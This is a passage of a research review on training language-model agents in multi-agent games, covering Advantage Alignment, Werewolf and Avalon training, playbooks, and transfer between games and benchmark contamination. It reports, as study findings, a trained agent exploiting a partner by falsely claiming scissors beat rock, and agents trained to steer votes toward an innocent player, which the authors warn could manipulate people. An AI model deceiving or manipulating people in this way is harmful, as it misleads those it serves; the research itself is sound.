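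Piche and colleagues replaced this training with a method called Advantage Alignment, which other researchers had developed for small neural networks. The advantage of a move is how much better it turned out than the average result in the same situation. Ordinary training gives a move credit equal to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner:

credit = own advantage now + β × (partner's advantage now) × (own advantages so far)

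Here β sets the strength of the new term, and recent rounds count more than earlier ones. Suppose β is 1, all earlier rounds count equally, and a generous offer lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Ordinary training gives the offer a credit of −1, which discourages it. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +3, the new credit is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, so training encourages the offer. If they add up to −3, the credit is −7 and training discourages it strongly. Over many games, the agent learns to be generous to partners that have treated it well and to punish those that have not. Training requires both players' rewards, but the finished agent plays without seeing its partner's rewards.

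The researchers also had the agent play about half its training games against older versions of itself, so that it could not adapt only to the newest one.

### How the trained agents treated other partners

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this method eight times for each game. For comparison in Trust-and-Split, they trained greedy agents on their own reward and cooperative agents on the two players' combined reward. The table shows average points per round.

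| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with its copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents earned far more with copies of themselves than greedy agents did, and lost little to greedy partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with cooperative partners and defected against a constant defector after losing the first round.

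Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs still ended in greedy play, so these averages combine successes and failures. If agents from those two runs scored 27.5 with copies of themselves, agents from the other six averaged about 46. The failed runs may also explain why the agents seem to exploit cooperative partners. If agents from the failed runs treated those partners as the greedy agents did, agents from the other six averaged about 43 points to their partners' 44, so on average they did not exploit them.

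A harder test is whether a new agent can learn to exploit a trained one. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent to maximize its own reward against a frozen partner. When the partner was OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the Qwen agent learned to take most of the value, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. It learned to cooperate with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, because no other strategy earned more reward.

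In all these tests, agents met new partners but played only the game they had trained on. The results therefore show transfer to new partners, but not whether the skill transfers to new payoffs, rules or wording. The training method also did not carry over easily to another model. When the researchers applied it to Olmo 3 7B with the settings they had used for Qwen, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text.

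### Variety among training partners

When Piche and colleagues removed the new term but kept the older versions as partners, every run became greedy. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that a different mix of partners can have a much larger effect. They trained small neural networks, not language models, on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly set chances of cooperating after each possible outcome. Ordinary training on their own reward led the learners to cooperate with each other. They defected against each other if they trained only with another learner, or if the researchers told them which partner they were facing.

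The explanation has three steps, and Weis and colleagues tested each one. First, an agent that meets many unknown partners has to learn during the game how its current partner behaves and adjust to it. Second, an agent that adjusts can be exploited, because a partner can make cooperation worthwhile for it while keeping the larger share. In the experiment, a new agent trained against a frozen adaptive agent learned to exploit it in this way. Third, when two such exploiters trained together, they pushed each other towards cooperation.

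Older versions of one agent may differ too little to start this process, which could be why they weren't enough in the experiment by Piche and colleagues. Neither study tested its agents in a different game.

An agent that can influence how its partner learns does not necessarily use that ability to cooperate. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents steered learning opponents towards shared gains in games such as the Stag Hunt, but towards outcomes that maximised the agents' own payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

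### Reading other players and influencing them

In games with conversation, a reward for winning also doesn't show which action mattered. A villager in Werewolf can correctly accuse a hidden wolf and still lose because the other villagers vote badly.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first trained one player at a time in six hidden-role games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. Training succeeded most clearly in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies leave a public record of what each player did.

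The researchers then rewarded particular skills. To train a model to read other players, they showed it part of a game and scored its guesses about the hidden roles. In Avalon, a game in which hidden traitors sabotage a team's missions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Models from other developers improved too. In Werewolf, Qwen2.5-7B's score for identifying the wolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day of the game and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. The larger gain on the third day suggests that it had learned to use the evidence that builds up as players talk and vote.

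Rewarding wins did work for one role in Avalon, the Assassin. The Assassin can win at the end of the game by naming the player who is secretly Merlin, so rewarding it for winning is close to rewarding it for reading other players correctly.

Agents became more influential when training rewarded influence directly. In one task, the other Avalon players voted on a proposed team before and after reading the trained agent's message, and the reward depended on the result and on how many votes had changed. Across five models, the group voted as the agent intended 11 to 21 percentage points more often. In another task, where an agent on the werewolf's side had to draw votes towards an innocent player, the gains ranged from 2 to 29 points. The reward does not distinguish persuading a group from deceiving it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the same training could be used to manipulate people.

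Better influence can hurt an agent's own team if the agent persuades others to suspect the wrong player. Before any training, prompting Qwen3-4B villagers to plan how to sway others lowered their win rate from 21% to 12%. When the prompt also asked them to work out who the wolves were, their win rate rose to 34%.

Zhang and colleagues trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for reading and influencing other players and for events such as voting out a wolf. In nine-player Werewolf, the villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Winning itself was not rewarded, but villagers win by voting out wolves, which was rewarded, so the win rate is not a fully independent check.

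To test the trained villagers outside training, the researchers had nine other models play the wolves, for 100 games each. The villagers won between 72% and 96% of the games, depending on the opponent. The researchers did not report how untrained villagers did against the same models, so these figures alone do not show how much the training helped. A separate comparison gives better evidence. Raters who did not know which villagers were trained scored 74 matched pairs of games. They gave the trained side a higher overall score in 42 pairs and a lower one in seven. The trained side averaged 2.52 out of 5, compared with 1.43 for the untrained side. The paper describes the raters as invited people but also discusses an overlap between the evaluator and the model Qwen3.7-Plus, so a language model may have supplied some of the ratings.

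These tests changed the opponents but not the teammates, since one trained model controlled every villager. A style of argument that persuades copies of the same model might not persuade different teammates. The tests also used the game the model had trained on, where motives are less mixed than in bargaining because players share their team's goal and directly oppose the other team.

### Lessons from simpler games

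In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested whether agents could apply lessons from easier games to a harder one with new rules. They used four open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Each group of agents first played two short versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-round public goods game. The final test was a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the game logs and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts without changing the models' weights.

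Agents that had taken this course earned 153.6 tokens on average, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by agents that went straight to the final game. The lessons seem to have caused the drop. When the researchers kept the same games but replaced the lessons with empty advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents earned 251.1 tokens on average. In 62% of the reasoning the researchers examined from the full course, agents showed what Madmoun and Lahlou call "learned pessimism". One agent cited the Prisoner's Dilemma as its reason for defecting from the first round, although the final game was longer and allowed punishment.

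The agents had learned something true about short Prisoner's Dilemmas and applied it where it didn't hold. Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that a course starting with coordination games, or with lessons written by people, might have helped. The size of the loss is also uncertain. In a separate experiment, agents without lessons averaged only 184.4 in what appears to be the same final game, which would make the loss 17%.

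The researchers also tested a simpler approach, letting agents send one word before they chose. In a four-player Stag Hunt with four different models, this raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. Because the message changes the game rather than the agent, the result is not a case of transfer, but it does show that the agents could already coordinate once they could signal their intentions.

Talking helped less when players had a reason to break their word. In the public goods game with punishment, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average earnings from 184.4 to 127.5, as other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. When the researchers raised the pool's multiplier from 1.6 to 4, everyone contributed and earnings rose slightly. But if four players share the pool equally, a multiplier of 4 returns a full token to the contributor for each token contributed,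 so players gain nothing by holding back and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

### Playbooks written after self-play

SocialGym tested whether a model could write useful lessons for itself. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B played ten games against their own copies, read the records and wrote a strategy playbook. The model then played one side with the playbook in its prompt, against the same model without it. The experiment used Werewolves, Spyfall and Resistance, all hidden-role games.

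| Source of the playbook | GPT-5-mini, change in Elo | Qwen3-32B, change in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| The same game | +51 (16 to 90) | +22 (−9 to 55) |
| All three games together | −25 (−64 to 16) | −21 (−69 to 16) |
| The other two games | −13 (−51 to 24) | −45 (−88 to −7) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. A gain of 51 points would raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 57%. Most of the gain came from Werewolves, where GPT-5-mini's wolves won 67% of their games with the playbook and 37% without it. Further rounds of play and reflection did not increase the gain.

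The last row shows transfer to new rules. Neither model benefited from advice drawn from other games, and Qwen3-32B did measurably worse with it. All three games involve finding or hiding secret opponents, so lessons from one should have been more likely to help in another.

Advice can also fail because of a single bad idea. In another condition, GPT-5-mini wrote and revised a playbook from the rules alone, and its rating fell by 157 points. The playbook recommended announcing a vote against someone to see who would defend them. Wolves that followed this advice on the first day drew attention to themselves and received 82% of the villagers' votes.

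### Training on one game and testing on another

In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence on transfer to new payoffs. They fine-tuned 49 small language models (3 billion parameters or fewer) on each of 15 simple games in turn, and tested every resulting model on the other 14. The prompts did not name the games, and the researchers shuffled the labels and order of the moves. They trained the models to match a Nash equilibrium, so a model trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma learned to defect.

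Whether training helped depended mainly on which game was used for training and which for testing. This pairing accounted for 77.1% of the variation in transfer, while the choice of model accounted for 2.8%. Training on the Prisoner's Dilemma helped in Deadlock and Compromise, where defecting is also always best, but gave no meaningful help in the harmony game, where cooperating is always best.

A model that had learned to find the best move by comparing payoffs should have chosen correctly in all four games. The pattern would make sense if the model chose whichever move has the higher payoff when the two players choose differently, though the study did not test for this shortcut. In all four games that move is defecting, which is right in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise but wrong in the harmony game.

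Chicken and a pure coordination game were among the best games to train on, but this may be weak evidence of social skill. Both games have several equilibria, and in such cases the researchers trained the models towards the one in which players choose between their moves at random. In the coordination game, this means giving each move the same probability. A model that learns to do this is never completely wrong, and it may come fairly close in the many other games where the target was also a random mix.

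*Pedagogical Games* reports transfer to situations much less like the training games. It fine-tuned a model on games described only in numbers, using explicit moral rewards instead of the model's own payoff. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings, where both the rules and the wording were different. The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, so the choice of training game mattered here too. However, a model can avoid harmful actions without cooperating with a partner whose interests conflict with its own.

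Reports of transfer are hard to judge when the training and test games are similar. *MoralReason* (2025) raises this objection to earlier work that gave a model moral rewards in one game and found the same conduct in similar games. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained models by self-play on cooperative and competitive two-player games, and reports better performance in general multi-agent systems and on standard reasoning tasks. These tests differ substantially from the training games, but a model can improve on them by getting better at shared problem-solving without getting better at handling conflicts of interest.

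### When test games become training data

Games that work well as tests also work well for training. He et al. point out that SocialGym's results could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. But once a developer trains a model on a public set of games, the model's scores on them no longer show how it handles unfamiliar ones.

In the playbook experiment, GPT-5-mini improved by 51 points in games it had practised but showed no gain when it had practised other games instead. A leaderboard made up of the practised games would have recorded only the improvement, which could mislead readers about whether the skill transfers. The score would be genuine, but like the win by hand-written rules in the 2023 Melting Pot contest, it would be evidence only about the games played.

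It is also hard to compare models released at different times. If a new model does better than an older one on games published between their release dates, it may be more skilled or may have trained on those games. Outsiders often cannot check which. Removing exact copies of the games from the training data would not be enough, because models in the experiment by Caiata and colleagues improved at Deadlock after training only on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

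One remedy is to generate new games for each test. *GENSTRAT* (2026) uses a program that generates rules and lets testers set how complex each game is. Players have incomplete information. A developer could still train on thousands of games from the same generator, so the next game would have new rules but be of a familiar type, much like the final scenarios of the Concordia Contest, which were new versions of substrates that the teams had practised on.

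Once a secret game is published, it can end up in models' training data. The Concordia organisers have released their final scenarios, so the training data of any model trained since then may include them.
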